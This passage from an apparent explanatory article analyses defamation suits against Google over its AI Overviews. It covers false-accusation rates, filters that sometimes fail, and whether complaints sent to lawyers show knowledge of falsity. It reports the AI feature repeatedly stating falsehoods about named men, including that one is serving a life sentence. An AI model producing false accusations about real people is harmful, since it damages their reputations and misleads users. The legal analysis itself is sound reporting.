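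A single repetition of a false statement doesn't prove that a company ignored a complaint about it. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask about the accountant and 30% of them receive the false accusation. A filter that reduced this to 0.3% would cut the number from 300 people to 3. Someone who kept asking would still have an even chance of seeing the accusation within about 231 attempts. Comparing the company's logs from before and after the complaint could show whether it added a filter that occasionally fails or did nothing.

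Keene's allegations show why the exact wording of each statement matters. He says that he complained in May and June 2025, that Google privately apologised for an unknown error, and that on 15 June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. If this is true, the same falsehood came back about a year after Google learned of it, perhaps because a correction stopped working when Google updated the system. His amended complaint, filed in October, also covers newer statements, such as one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". His complaints in 2025 don't by themselves show that Google knew these newer statements were false, because they make different claims about him.

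Public figures must also prove that the right people knew a statement was false. Google argued that Starbuck's letters went to its legal department, not to the engineers responsible for the output. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers were the wrong people, since creating and managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". Accepting Google's argument would have let a company protect itself by never forwarding complaints. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule that required him to do so this early in the case, and Google's engineers are better able than he is to say which corrections were possible in August 2025.
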